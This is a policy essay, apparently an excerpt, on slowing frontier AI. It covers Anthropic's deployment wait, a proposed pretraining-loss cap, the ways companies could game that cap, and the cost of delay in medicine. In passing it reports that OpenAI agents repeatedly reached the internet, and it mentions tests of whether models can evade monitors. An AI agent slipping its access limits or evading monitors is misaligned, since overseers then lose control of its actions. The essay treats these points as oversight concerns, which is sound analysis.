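Slowing AI down would give people more time for all four steps. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic and its competitors should improve their models more slowly so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, Anthropic turned part of this into a plan. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days.

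Anthropic's current 14-day wait is short compared with how long problems have taken to surface. OpenAI took 54 days to realize that its agents were repeatedly getting onto the internet, and METR spent 78 days on its assessment of Anthropic. These comparisons are inexact, since METR was studying a whole company rather than a single model. Still, a 90-day wait would be long enough for either piece of work.

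OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of limit in November, based on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until people were better at understanding and monitoring AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss, which doesn't need a new set of tasks every few months, has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

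Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan shared Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of common measures, but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with ability scores from Anthropic's index.

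| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the most capable of the four. It might also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Kaplan would instead combine a score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research, and would have outside auditors check the figures. This would catch a model like o3, but it would bring back the problem of tests that go out of date.

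Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, found more weaknesses in the loss limit but still supported it. A company could cheat by training a model never to produce the letter Z. Whenever the test text contained a Z, *p* would be zero and the loss infinite, even if the model were otherwise highly capable. An auditor would spot that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Developers could also keep discovering better training methods and save them until the limit was lifted, then make a sudden jump in capability. Larsen and colleagues think a flawed limit is a useful start because developers could improve it. That seems right if the limit is combined with a measure of the finished model, but much less so if developers treat the limit as sufficient.

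The same build-up can happen when a company slows only its public releases while its staff go on using stronger and stronger models.

People who agree on the need to slow down disagree about how much. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and it should be possible to build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, answers that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants developers to pause research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. The disagreement is mostly about how close researchers are to making very capable AI safe, which none of the three tools can measure.

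### What delay costs

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei gives this as a reason for wanting AI to advance medicine quickly. Suppose the triage assistant would prevent ten deaths a year across the region. Adding three months to a stage would then mean two or three more deaths. The delay is worthwhile if it has, say, a 10% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, because it would save five lives on average, but not if the chance is 1%. For a frontier model, the possible harm may be far greater and harder to reverse, which favours waiting, but nobody can reliably estimate its probability.

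Another objection is that most harm from AI may come from ordinary systems that change slowly, such as a hiring filter or a note-taking tool that a hospital keeps for years. If so, a 13-month sandbox phase is quick enough, and regulators would do more good by inspecting these products than by trying to keep up with each new model. Nobody appears to have counted AI harms by type of system well enough to settle this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks even Anthropic's precautions fall far short, but he agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from their economic and social effects. Models have also improved fastest at tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. They are still weaker at work that needs judgement, including much of what a triage nurse does.

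The objection is strongest for products that stay the same, but many don't, because the underlying model may change several times a year. A hospital can partly address this in its contract by requiring the supplier to keep the version the hospital tested and to give three months' notice of any change. The hospital would then miss some improvements and would still have to watch for changes in how patients use the assistant, but its test results would describe the model in use.
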